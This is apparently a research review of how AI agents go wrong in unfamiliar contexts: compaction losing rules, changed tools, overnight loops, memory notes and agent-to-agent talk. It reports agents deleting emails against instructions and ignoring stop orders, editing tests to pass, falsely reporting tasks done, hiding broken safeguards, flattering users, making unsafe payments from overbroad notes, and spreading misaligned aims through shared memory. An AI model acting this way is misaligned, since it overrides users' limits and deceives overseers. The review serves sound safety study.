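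But the newer models were less reliable when they continued a run that had already gone wrong. The researchers let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps, then gave its whole history to a newer model to continue. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Models that reason before acting resisted drift better, but only GPT-5.1 did so consistently across the experiments. Results also varied from run to run and depended heavily on the setting, as a second simulation, set in a hospital emergency room, showed.

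Some of this drift looks more like poor execution than a change of goal. In one version, most models recognised the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but failed to sell the wrong ones they already held. Menon and colleagues still count this as drift because the instructions required using the whole budget.

The theory of compounding errors would predict this fragility. A strong model rarely makes GPT-4o mini's mistakes, so training on its own runs gives it little practice in recovering from them. It could still encounter a history of such mistakes in deployment, for example if a scaffold passes a difficult job from a cheap model to a better one.

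### Rules lost in compaction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to suggest which emails in an inbox to delete or archive, but to do nothing until told. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and Yue wrote in a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) that the agent "lost my original instruction". The agent began trashing and archiving hundreds of emails. Yue repeatedly told it to stop and eventually had to shut it down from the computer it was running on (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1542*, 2026).

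Weeks of success on the test inbox showed only how the agent handled inboxes small enough to fit in its context. The loss of an instruction during compaction can explain why the agent started deleting emails, but not why it continued after new orders to stop. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as wondering whether a leftover instruction to "be proactive" had played a part.

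In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation 100 times with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Before compaction, the agent never deleted an email without permission. After compaction, when a scripted user told it to continue, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. This happened in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%).

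This comparison alone can't prove that the missing rule caused the deletions, since a poor summary may mislead an agent in other ways. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, ran a more direct test with the model GLM-5.1. The agent broke the rule in 60% of trials when the summary left it out, and in none when Chen put it back into the same summary.

Chen's main experiment helps to separate lost instructions from lost restraint. Seven models each handled nine tasks in which a rule forbade something that a user later requested. No model broke a rule while the full history was in context. After the history was compacted, the models broke rules in 30% of trials, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Violations rose by an average of 50 percentage points for company rules that a model could not have known in advance, such as a $100 spending limit, but by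 only 6 points for rules against acts that models often refuse without being told to, such as revealing a customer's social security number.

Compaction mostly removed what the agent had been told, while restraint from training largely survived. In trials where Chen never stated a rule, the models took the action it would have forbidden 47% of the time, more often than after compaction. Sending a contract to an outside lawyer, for example, is normal for an assistant unless someone has forbidden it. Violations of the safety norms did rise in some cases, mainly deleting production data and reading a secret key. In those cases, the models' trained caution had probably been incomplete from the start, and the written rule had compensated for that.

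Chen used unusually short summaries, which are more likely to lose a rule. When Chen tightened the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. Whether an agent broke rules depended more on the model that wrote the summary than on the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of trials when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's.

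It is less clear how often rules disappear in practice. Wang and colleagues inserted constraints into long histories and found that summaries kept only 17% of them. Most of the summarizing models were open-weight, many of the histories were stitched together from separate conversations, and the constraint usually came at the beginning. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that in 44 real coding sessions, summaries kept 81% of users' constraints. The 81% figure is probably the better guide to ordinary coding work, but it is an average. Summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build and 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone.

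Salle and colleagues also tested stronger models on long tasks. In one, models had to rebuild a program from its documentation and behaviour while following three rules against cheating, including a ban on using the internet. On average, about one of the three rules was missing from the summary after the first compaction and about two after the tenth, even though the summary prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.7 rules, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5 and never lost all three.

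The agents' competence held up much better than their adherence to the rules. Task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely depended on how early compaction began, and GPT-5.4's scores did not fall even in runs with 16 or more compactions. An agent could recover its progress by re-reading its files, but not the rules, which existed only in the context. In the padding experiments, refusals and competence had often changed together, which limited the harm an agent could do. After compaction, however, an agent can lose the instructions about how to use its skills while remaining just as capable, and a developer who looked only at task scores would not notice.

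Compaction could also make long runs safer, because it keeps the context closer to the lengths that training covered. Some developers now train models to do it. Salle and colleagues note that Cursor, which makes coding tools, has its Composer model summarise its own work during reinforcement learning. Whether the summaries preserve rules depends on what the training rewards, since a summary can leave out what the user had forbidden and still be good enough to finish the task.

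Changes to the scaffold can prevent much of the loss without retraining. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no additional violations when the rule was in the system message, which the scaffold preserved. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and keep a separate list of constraints, which they attached to the summary. The list captured over 90% of constraints, and models then chose the permitted option in at least 93% of test questions.

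Agents sometimes break rules that are still in their context. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction right after compaction in the inbox experiment, the agent still deleted emails without permission in 13 of 100 sessions. In Salle and colleagues' program-building task, the agents that cheated started before the first compaction, while the context still contained all three rules.

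## Unfamiliar tool outputs and unusual set-ups

Even a short run can be unfamiliar to an agent if a tool returns something that no training environment produced, or if an operator runs the agent in a way its developer never planned for.

### How tool outputs become evidence

An agent can't look at a calendar or a warehouse directly. It calls a tool, and the text that comes back is its only evidence of what is there. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, write the agent's history before step t as

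h_t = (q, a_1, o_1, ..., a_{t−1}, o_{t−1})

where q is the user's request, each a is an action and each o is the observation that came back. The agent chooses its next action from this history, so a misleading third observation is part of the evidence for every action from the fourth onwards. Suppose a faulty stock tool returns an empty list. An agent that takes this to mean the shop has sold out may reorder the item, tell customers to expect a delay and record a shortage in the monthly report. All of these steps are sensible if the shelves are empty, so checking them one by one wouldn't reveal the mistake.

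Agents sometimes mishandle correct outputs too. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,000 tasks in fields such as medicine and law. Many tasks needed a tool that returned a value no model would guess. The best model reached a clean tool-use rate of 86.33%. In some failed runs, a model called the right tool and then ignored its result or made one up.

### Four kinds of shift

Lv and colleagues sort the differences between training and use into four kinds. Users may word their requests differently. The available tools may have new names, rules or dependencies. The observations may arrive in a new format or as errors. Finally, the whole domain may change, so requests, tools and observations all look different while the underlying problem stays the same.

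To measure the effects, the researchers trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer questions about places in Beijing using 12 tools that looked up details such as phone numbers, coordinates and ticket prices. They trained one version to copy worked examples and another by reinforcement learning. Both versions then answered 880 test questions, first with everything unchanged and then with changes that were not in either version's training.

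| Shift | What changed | Correct after copying examples | Correct after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 82% | 91% |
| Requests | Irrelevant chat around the question | 75% | 61% |
| Tools | A tool kept its name, but its description now ruled out the old use | 41–57% | 64–74% |
| Tools | The order in which tools depend on each other was reversed | 40% | 44% |
| Observations | A tool returned an error, and a substitute was available | 46–61% | 54–76% |
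| Observations | The error message named the substitute | 49–65% | 89–90% |
| Domain | Map questions became medical ones | 59% | 88% |

The researchers altered three tools, one at a time, and the ranges cover all three. These ranges understate the damage because many questions didn't need the altered tool. About 28% of the questions in the dataset concerned distances. When the distance tool returned an error, the version that had copied examples lost nearly 24 percentage points, so it must have failed on most of the distance questions.

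Reinforcement learning helped most when the tool's reply indicated what to do next. When an error message showed that the distance tool now required mode 3, the reinforcement-learning version changed the setting and tried again, while the other version looked up an unrelated phone number. But a friendly preamble about old notes and pleasant days reduced the performance of the reinforcement-learning version more, and reversed dependencies reduced the performance of both sharply.

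The result closest to a failure of good conduct came from questions that were impossible to answer because a tool was down and had no substitute. The version trained on examples declined to answer only 0.2% of the time. The reinforcement-learning version usually noticed the failure but often answered anyway. In one run it said that the distance tool was unavailable and proposed assuming a distance of 10,000 metres. Lv and colleagues think this happened because the training rewards were designed as if every question had an answer.

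The model had only 7 billion parameters and did simple look-ups, so the percentages are a poor guide to what frontier agents do. But the patterns held when the researchers retrained both versions with a live driving-distance service instead of the simulated one.

### Ordinary errors and changes of meaning

Ordinary tool errors are probably common in training, since a coding agent that practises on a command line will constantly meet missing files and failed commands. Developers rarely publish how often tools fail in their environments, however. An agent can also meet errors without learning the right response to them. Lv and colleagues' reinforcement-learning agent received basic error codes in training and still invented distances.

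The objection is also much weaker when the meaning of a tool's inputs or outputs changes. An ordinary error comes with a message, and the usual remedies, such as retrying or using another tool, work in many settings. But if a task list that used to treat priority 1 as the highest starts treating 4 as the highest, the old call still goes through and nothing looks wrong.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma et al., 2026) compared explicit tool errors with outputs that were well-formed but wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when every tool worked, 49% when a tool's first response was an error, and about 6% when the first response was wrong but looked normal. Part of this gap would exist whatever the training, because wrong values are harder to spot than explicit errors. But when the prompt warned the model about tool failures, its success with wrong values rose to about 28%. The warning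 didn't make the wrong values easier to spot, so in many of the earlier failures the model could have caught the problem but didn't check for it.

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested changed meaning more cleanly in *Experience Rot*. They gave six models simulated services such as a calendar and a task list. An agent first completed a task, such as scheduling a meeting. The service then changed one detail without notice, and the agent received a similar task. In one case, the service renamed the participant field from "attendees" to "guests". The new tool definition showed the change, but agents often wrote "attendees" again. The service accepted the call and stored a meeting with no participants.

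When the documentation didn't explain what a number meant, agents with no earlier experience succeeded in 63% of tasks, those with still-valid experience in 100%, and those with experience from before the change in 23%. The final tasks were the same for all three groups, so the drop from 63% to 23% came from the agents' earlier success. When the documentation was complete, agents new to the task succeeded in 88–100% of runs, but those with outdated experience still failed in most runs. In 347 of those 348 failed runs, the agent wrongly told the user that the task was done, though this was partly excusable because the service had replied that it accepted the call.

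Tools change often. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined the version histories of 515 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. By the latest versions, developers had modified or withdrawn 54.6% of the original tools. Many of these changes, such as a reworded description, keep the tool's meaning. They can still confuse a model, but they are easier to fix than other changes. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026), which covers only changes of this kind, an automatic repair method raised one small model's accuracy on 200 questions from 58% to 80.5%.

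Live services can also fail without an error message. *SilentProbe* (Xu et al., 2026) describes services that drop a filter from a request and return a plausible list that is too broad. It tested five production services for this, and four accepted an undeclared setting but ignored it.

Agents seem to do better when they habitually check their results. In Xu and colleagues' tests, telling agents that the service had been updated raised success only from 46% to 50%, while telling them to read back what they had stored raised it to 91% but more than doubled the number of model calls. One model, Qwen3.8-Flash, read back every change without being told to and nearly always recovered. Developers could therefore train agents in this habit without having to predict every way a tool might change, though the services tested were small and each changed in only one respect.

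### Loops, pressure and stale dates

Operators can put a model in an unfamiliar situation even when all its tools work. *AIs will be used in “unhinged” configurations*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, collects examples. Its main example is the "Ralph Wiggum loop", a short script that gives a coding agent the same prompt repeatedly until the task is done. Versions exist for Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Cursor, and people routinely leave them running overnight. Users usually prompt the agent to keep going until it has met every criterion, and the standard advice is to start with no guardrails and add some when the agent fails.

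Such a loop can produce more bad outcomes even if the agent behaves no worse on any single pass. Suppose that on each pass the agent has a chance s of finishing the task honestly and a chance c of making the tests pass by cheating, for example by editing them. The loop stops when the tests pass. If the passes are independent, the chance that the loop ends in cheating is

c / (s + c)

If an agent cheats on 1% of passes, about 2% of loops end in cheating on an easy task, where s, the chance of honest success per pass, is 50%. On a task that is nearly beyond the agent, where s is 2%, a third of loops do. The share rises because the loop continues after each honest failure and stops at the first apparent success. Real passes aren't independent, because each one inherits the files that the last one left, but running a loop on a task that is too hard should still be dangerous.

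Prompts can also press an agent to succeed or to save resources. One system prompt for Google's Gemini coding tool told the model in capital letters that it was critical to follow the guidelines and avoid using too many tokens. The post also cites tests in which Google's Gemma model wrote increasingly distressed reasoning after a user told it several times in a row that it was wrong. These examples show that pressure is common and can change a model's tone, but neither shows an agent breaking a rule because of it.

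Some unusual situations arise by accident. A model's training data ends at some date, and the model may not know how much time has passed since then unless the scaffold supplies the current date. Gemini 3, for example, refused to believe that it was 2025 and accused the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy of faking the evidence. According to the post, such a model may mistake real requests for fiction, which matters most when it controls real accounts.

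Gemini models have also gotten stuck repeating their reasoning, producing thousands of tokens about what they are about to do. According to the post, this happens in 3–5% of simultaneous requests in some configurations, and a model in this state may keep calling tools. Someone watching would probably stop it, but in an unattended overnight loop it could continue for hours.

### Strange tests and strange use

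The post uses these cases to answer a common criticism of safety tests, that those revealing serious problems tend to be far-fetched. In one benchmark prompt, the model plays a secret service agent, and the president asks it whether there has been a security breach. In a well-known blackmail scenario, the prompt tells the model to consider its own goals and says that its deletion will wipe them. The post accepts that such tests deserve criticism, but points out that real use also includes heavy pressure, a lack of supervision and models that doubt their surroundings are real. If testers removed every strange feature from their scenarios, they would leave many real deployments untested.

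This is a good argument for testing strange set-ups, but a weaker one for any particular test, because a test can be strange in different ways from real use. An agent in an overnight loop is under pressure to pass its tests, but it doesn't usually face deletion. A blackmail result is evidence about loops only if the same kind of pressure causes the behaviour in both.

The post's clearest case of bad conduct comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The model set a configuration variable whose name included DO_NOT_USE_FOR_SOMETHING_ELSE_OR_YOU_WILL_BE_FIRED. In another case, it shut down all of the user's processes because it thought one of its own was broken. Both happened during ordinary work inside Anthropic, so they are weak evidence that unusual set-ups make agents reckless. They fit better with the idea that running in a loop gives an agent's existing habits more chances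 to cause harm. Several of the other examples involve Google's models, and one commenter suspects that Gemini is unusually "neurotic".

The author makes only modest claims for the argument, which concerns accidents more than misalignment. The author has no specific route to catastrophe in mind, but accidents could do more damage as agents gain more access and independence.

### Real coding sessions and benchmark tasks

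Coding offers the best comparison between tests and real use. *RealSWE* (2026) reports that 93 developers reviewed 1,699 tasks for the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and kept 500, removing those with vague descriptions or badly scoped tests. This makes scores easier to interpret but removes much of what makes real requests difficult.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers used coding agents on public projects. Benchmark tasks mostly require finished code in one go, but the most common specific request in these sessions was to explain existing code or behaviour (18.2% of prompts), ahead of writing new code (12.1%). In sessions with Claude Code, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work about half the time, while the agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe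 Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adds that requirements change during real work and that one job can stretch over several sessions.

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compared 43 benchmarks with 1,016 US occupations and found that agent development leans towards programming, although most jobs and pay are in other fields.

However, benchmarks are only a rough stand-in for training data, and agents didn't do badly in the SWE-chat sessions. An AI grader gave 87.5% of the sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success, although abandoned sessions may be missing from the dataset.

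SWE-chat shows that real requests are messier than benchmark tasks, but this supports only part of the case for "unhinged" use, because most of the mess comes from a person who is present and complaining. Many unattended loops are probably missing, since its users are early adopters who chose to publish their sessions, and Baumann and colleagues filtered out activity that seemed to come from automated bots.

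Baumann and colleagues report that a team at the research organisation Transluce found severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9% of the sessions and exaggerated claims of success in 1.8%. To test whether good behaviour weakens in unfamiliar situations, someone would have to compare these rates between ordinary and unusual sessions.

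## Persistent memory and notes that agents write for themselves

Two agents with the same model, tools and request can still start from different contexts, because each may have notes from its earlier sessions. A developer can list the common tools and scaffolds before releasing a model, but not the notes, because agents write them after release and they differ from user to user.

### What agents write down and when they read it

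An agent's model normally learns nothing between sessions. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the model remembers only what it saves to disk. Persistent memory is therefore text that the scaffold stores and later puts back into the context.

Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of text that Claude Code keeps between sessions. Users write instruction files, with rules such as which tests to run before saving a change. The agent also writes its own notes on things like build commands, debugging lessons and the user's preferences, and it decides what is worth keeping. This note-taking is on by default. At the start of each session, the scaffold loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main notes file, whichever comes first, and the agent opens more detailed files when it needs them. Anthropic warns that the model treats both the instructions and the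 notes as context and may not follow them strictly.

Companies that build agents on Claude can use Anthropic's *Memory tool*, which lets the model create, edit and delete files that last between sessions. The API automatically adds an instruction to view these files before doing anything else and to record progress in case the context disappears. OpenClaw keeps separate files for the user's profile, lasting facts and decisions, and daily notes. Other systems search a large store of records and retrieve only those that resemble the current request.

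### A billion possible memories

Suppose an agent's memory can contain 30 notes, each of which is independently present or absent. The number of possible memories is

2^30 = 1,073,741,824

If an agent has 30 notes and each could have been written in two versions, there are about 1.07 billion possible combinations. Amazon's 3.1 million sandboxes would have covered only 0.3% of these, even if each had contained a different combination. Real notes overlap between users, which reduces the variety, but they also come in far more than two versions. Almost any agent with months of notes is probably in a context that no training run contained.

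Most of these differences are harmless. An agent should treat a production database the same way whether its user prefers tabs or spaces. If each note affected conduct separately, a developer could test 30 notes instead of a billion combinations of them. If pairs of notes also mattered, the developer would have 435 pairs to test as well. The number of combinations is a problem only if conduct depends on many notes jointly. It is more useful to ask whether ordinary notes change what an agent does in unrelated tasks.

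Dabas, Jeong and colleagues tested this on eight models in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026). Each model had to call a tool for a professional task with no memories, with a few mundane memories about the user's life, or with memories that revealed a trait such as impatience or thrift. In one scenario, the user liked to skim novels, and the task was to merge a large product catalogue. The user's reading habits should not have affected the task, but they could lead the agent to choose "quick" validation over "comprehensive".

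Compared with the no-memory condition, 5–12% of critical settings changed for the worse with mundane memories and 38–83% with trait memories. Some of the change with mundane memories may be ordinary variation between runs. Both sets of memories made the context about equally new to the model, so novelty alone seems to do little harm, and the content of the notes matters much more.

The high figures are worst cases, because a model rewrote each scenario over four attempts to maximize drift in GPT-5.2, and the researchers kept the most effective version. When they paired tasks with memories written for other tasks, with no shared vocabulary, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4. They also scanned 6,062 real tools and flagged 10% as having settings that matched such traits. The same method produced drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools but only 3 of 50 others, so drift seems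 unlikely in most tools.

### From small chores to large payments

Dabas and colleagues supplied most of the memories in their study, but Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, let the agents write their own. In the main experiment, a user asked for one of 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The first time the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to bother, using one of six phrasings. The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions.

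The researchers then loaded these notes into fresh sessions with simulated high-stakes tasks. In 200 scenarios, half from everyday life and half from coding, the agent could discover a reason to check with the user before acting. In 100 others, no user was available, but an optional check would have revealed a problem. A model rated the stakes of the chores at a median of 2 out of 10 and those of the later tasks at 9. The system prompt still told the agent to be careful with irreversible actions.

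Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in under 1% of runs without notes. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66–81% of runs and Opus in 35–58%, depending on the set of scenarios. In one case, a user said Sonnet could delete some benchmark results without asking for confirmation, and Sonnet recorded that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". When a user later asked it to apply a month-end payment configuration, Sonnet sent about $1.2 million to an unverified account in all ten runs with the note and in no runs without it.

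The notes also led agents to skip checks that would not have interrupted anyone. One user asked Sonnet to cancel a duplicate appointment. Comparing the two records would have shown that the bookings were for different people, but Sonnet, which had a note from an earlier chore, cancelled without comparing them.

Notes about feedback also affected the models' judgment. With notes from conversations in which upset users had asked for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem to a better one in 55% of pairs, up from 21%, and missed the error in 29% of incorrect math solutions, up from 22%. Other users complained that soft feedback had let their mistakes through. With notes from those conversations, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

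Liang and colleagues also studied cheating. An agent first made ten honest repairs to outdated tests. The code was correct and locked, so updating the test was the right fix. The researchers then gave the agent a locked safeguard that was broken and a correct test that caught the fault. Agents with notes often changed the test until it passed. In 79% of those cases, they rewrote the expected result to match the faulty one, so the test would fail if someone later fixed the safeguard. The researchers also used ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the written task, so an agent can pass only by cheating.

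| Model | Unsafe actions in everyday tasks, without and with notes | Broken safeguards hidden, without and with notes | Change in cheating on ImpossibleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% → 79% | 11% → 78% | up 4 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6% → 58% | 12% → 77% | up 19 points |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% → 39% | 3% → 82% | up 16 points |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% → 16% | 5% → 41% | up 45 points |
| Fable 5 | 1% → 5% | 0% → 5% | up 1 point |

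Models that resisted one kind of note did not always resist another. Opus 4.8 was fairly careful in the everyday tasks, but its cheating rate rose the most, from 29% to 74%. The rate for Fable 5, the strongest model, barely changed, from 18% to 19%. However, these figures count runs that hit a 300-message limit as honest. Among runs that finished, Fable 5's rate rose from 22% to 34%.

Each comparison uses the same task with and without a memory, so temptation and difficulty stay fixed, as in the ideal test of the critics' third premise. But besides making the context unfamiliar, the notes contained what looked like a user's standing instructions, which models are trained to follow. The model may therefore have made the unsafe payment because it misapplied a well-practised habit of obeying instructions.

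The experiments don't show how often this happens in real use. Liang and colleagues chose every later task to lie outside the situations the memory fitted, the memories came from short scripted sessions, and five of the six models were Anthropic's. The sixth, GPT-5.6, also acted unsafely more often with notes. When the researchers first filled most of the memory file with about 1,200 characters on unrelated interests such as gardening, the rates of unsafe action for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 changed by at most 5 percentage points. But a profile of about 2,300 characters lowered Sonnet 4.6's average from 80% to 53%, because the model then wrote fewer standing rules.

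### Overbroad writing and overbroad reading

Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can overextend a lesson from a past interaction. In overbroad writing, the agent records a memory whose wording covers situations in which the lesson isn't justified. In overbroad reading, the agent acts on a memory in a situation that the memory's wording doesn't cover.

Their minimal example has one context, c₀, in which acting without asking is right. Everywhere else it is harmful. The agent can write a note that keeps this condition or one that drops it:

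m_full = (act, c₀)

m_gist = (act, ·)

An agent that follows its notes exactly does no harm with m_full. With m_gist it acts without asking in every context, so its rate of harmful actions is P(x ≠ c₀), the probability that a later task x falls outside the original context. If clean-up chores made up a fifth of its later tasks, the remembered action would still be right for those, but the agent would act harmfully in the other 80%. An agent that interprets its notes too broadly would cause harm even with m_full.

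Both failures occurred. Between 69% and 94% of the Claude models' notes turned the user's remark into a standing rule, and a model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the instruction behind them. To test overbroad reading separately, the researchers gave agents the raw transcript of the chore instead of a note. A transcript can't be broader than the conversation it records, but the rate of unsafe actions still rose to 10–60% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Notes usually led to more unsafe actions than transcripts did, except in tasks where the agent applied a batch of decisions that someone had supposedly reviewed. In those tasks, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either a note or a transcript.

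Better-worded notes would therefore help but would not be enough. GPT-5.6 wrote standing rules in only 15% of its permission notes, and those notes still made it less careful.

### How memories build up

An agent's memory could become riskier as it grows, but this is hard to measure because the agent's work changes over the same period. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on an Enron mailbox covering 20 months as the company approached collapse. Violations such as leaks of private information accumulated, but they also did so for an assistant with no memory, because the emails had become more numerous and sensitive.

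The researchers froze the memory after every 200 interactions and gave the assistant the same 40 requests each time, with and without the memory. They counted a violation only if it occurred with the memory but not without it, and involved material they could trace to the memory. In a typical violation, a medical assistant answers a diabetic patient's question using another diabetic patient's records.

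Violations generally became more common as the history grew. In two simulated offices, the violation rate reached roughly 30–50% with memory systems that searched the whole history, but often stayed at 10–20% with one that favoured recent material. These rates are far higher than in ordinary use because the researchers chose requests that had caused a violation in a pilot run. A random sample of requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

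Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested coding agents that had written themselves a workflow note which, if followed carelessly, would expose passwords or other credentials. With no other notes in memory, none of the agents exposed them. After the researchers added 20,000 tokens of routine developer notes, the agents did so in two to seven of 20 tasks, depending on the model and platform. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the amount of text in memory can matter even when no single note is at fault. However, the added notes mentioned configurations and services, which may have made handling credentials look normal, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of length.

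Memory can also carry mistakes from one run into the next. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output. An agent that saves a flawed solution may copy it in later tasks and save those copies for reuse. Even a correct solution can mislead the agent, much as outdated experience misled the agents that Xu and colleagues tested on altered services. But memory also gives the agent a chance to correct mistakes, because the results of later tasks show which records are worth keeping.

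More experience doesn't always make an agent hide more broken safeguards. Liang and colleagues tested notes after one, five, ten and fifteen honest repairs. Sonnet 4.6 hid 52% of broken safeguards after one repair and 99% after fifteen, while Opus 4.8 hid 7%, 8%, 41% and 18% at the four stages. Each figure is based on only six notes, so chance may explain some of the variation.

### Whether memory can change an agent's aims

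The agents described so far misapplied lessons that were right in another situation. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that memory could also change what an agent is trying to do. Developers will give agents memory because a worker that can't learn has limited use. Agents will remember some beliefs, and those beliefs will affect how they apply their values. Herd compares this to a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian. An agent trained to be helpful and harmless to people might conclude that some AIs count as people, save that conclusion, and then act on the same values very differently.

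Herd adds that repeated reflection might settle an agent's loosely defined values into a stable set, which could be better or worse than what the developer intended. Herd calls this "value crystallization". The evidence for such changes is anecdotal. It consists mainly of reports, which Herd had not examined closely, of chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive. When Herd wrote this in April 2025, agents were not yet competent enough to direct their own memories, but Claude Code's agent now does so by default.

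Alex Mallen makes a related argument about selection in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025). Suppose many copies of a model share a memory and a few of them pick up an unwanted aim. A copy with a long-term aim has a reason to pass it on, because later copies could continue the work, while a copy whose aim ends with its current task does not. Shared memory would therefore tend to preserve long-term aims, even if they were very rare at first.

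Invented numbers show why tests before release could miss this. Suppose one session in a million leaves such a note. A test of 10,000 sessions would have about a 1% chance of including one. A million sessions of real use would have a chance of

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

If all those sessions shared one memory, every later session could read the note. If they were divided among 10,000 separate memories with 100 sessions each, at most 99 other sessions could read it directly.

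The copies that read a note must also accept its aim, and their training should lead most of them to reject a harmful one. The results in *The Memory Trap* make acceptance more plausible, since agents followed their notes too readily. When a user said to prioritise speed "here", 77–99% of each Claude model's notes recorded speed as a standing goal. But the user had asked for speed, and agents might be more likely to reject an aim that nobody requested.

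In 2025, Mallen called the risk of misalignment spreading during deployment speculative. In Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026), Mallen describes such spread as the most plausible near-term route to models that consistently work against their developers. Mallen still thinks it quite unlikely with current models, which are too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning. The main example is xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a time often called itself MechaHitler on X. That trait spread through public posts, so the example is weak evidence about hidden aims in private notes.

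### Reading, limiting and deleting notes

*Towards deployment-time misalignment continuation evals* (2026) points out that, to spread, unwanted aims must pass through channels such as memory files. People may be able to monitor these channels, though watching all of them would be expensive and could invade privacy. Claude Code's notes, for example, are plain text that users can open, correct or delete. Mallen adds that a developer can almost always reset a model to its initial state. Unwanted aims stored in memory are therefore easier to remove than those learned in training, which no one can remove by deleting a file.

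Reviewing an agent's notes offers limited protection. People who approve almost every permission request may not read the notes closely, and a note about skipping confirmation looks harmless until the agent applies it to a payment. Automated filters can miss problems too. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested older models and found that summaries of hostile conversations could pass a toxicity filter and still make later replies more hostile.

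Checking a memory against the task at hand may work better. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares each request with the retrieved records before the agent answers. It caught 97–98% of the violations that memory caused, but it also raised many false alarms. Mallen suggests a monitor without access to the agent's memory, so that the same notes can't influence it. However, such a monitor might lack the context to recognise a bad action.

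Limiting where notes apply would address overbroad writing. Claude Code already keeps separate notes for each code repository. Liang and colleagues propose that agents record who gave a permission, when, and for what task, and that the scaffold ask the user before the agent takes an irreversible action based on a remembered preference. They have not tested these measures. Asking the user should also protect against overbroad reading, because it doesn't depend on how the agent wrote or interpreted the note. Users would again face some of the questions they wanted to avoid, but perhaps not many. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's API records, the scaffold would ask at most about one question per 125 actions.

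## Agents that deal with other agents

Other AI agents can also write much of what an agent reads. This happens in three main ways. In a planned team, an operator gives several agents parts of one job and a channel for discussing it. In markets and forums, agents that work for different people meet as strangers. In unplanned contact, agents meant to work alone find one another. A developer can train for planned teams fairly directly, because it designs the roles and the channel. It can't know which strangers an agent will meet, and until recently it had little reason to build training environments for unplanned contact.

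### When every message comes from a model

Two models that always reply to each other may never stop, whereas a person eventually gets bored, changes the subject or closes the window. Copies of the same model also share habits, so one copy is unlikely to steer the conversation away from the other's habits.

In the best-known demonstration, reported in the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic connected two copies of the model 200 times and let them talk freely for 30 turns. The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average. Conversations often moved from greetings to philosophy, then to effusive gratitude, spiritual poetry and finally emoji or "silence". When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically before the spiritual phase.

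Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares this to having an AI copy an image repeatedly until the image becomes a caricature. Small biases can build up quickly. If each message took a theme 10% further than the last, the theme would roughly double in 7 messages and grow about 17-fold in 30.

Two idle copies exchanging poetry do no harm, but the same pattern appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though the model had a task or role. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of Anthropic's 2026 repeat of the experiment, reports different habits in later models. Claude Opus 4.6 most often talked about whether it was merely performing, and 55% of conversations between copies of Claude Mythos Preview ended in coherent loops about the conversation itself (*Section 7*). Training evidently changed what the models talked about, but many of their conversations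 still became repetitive.

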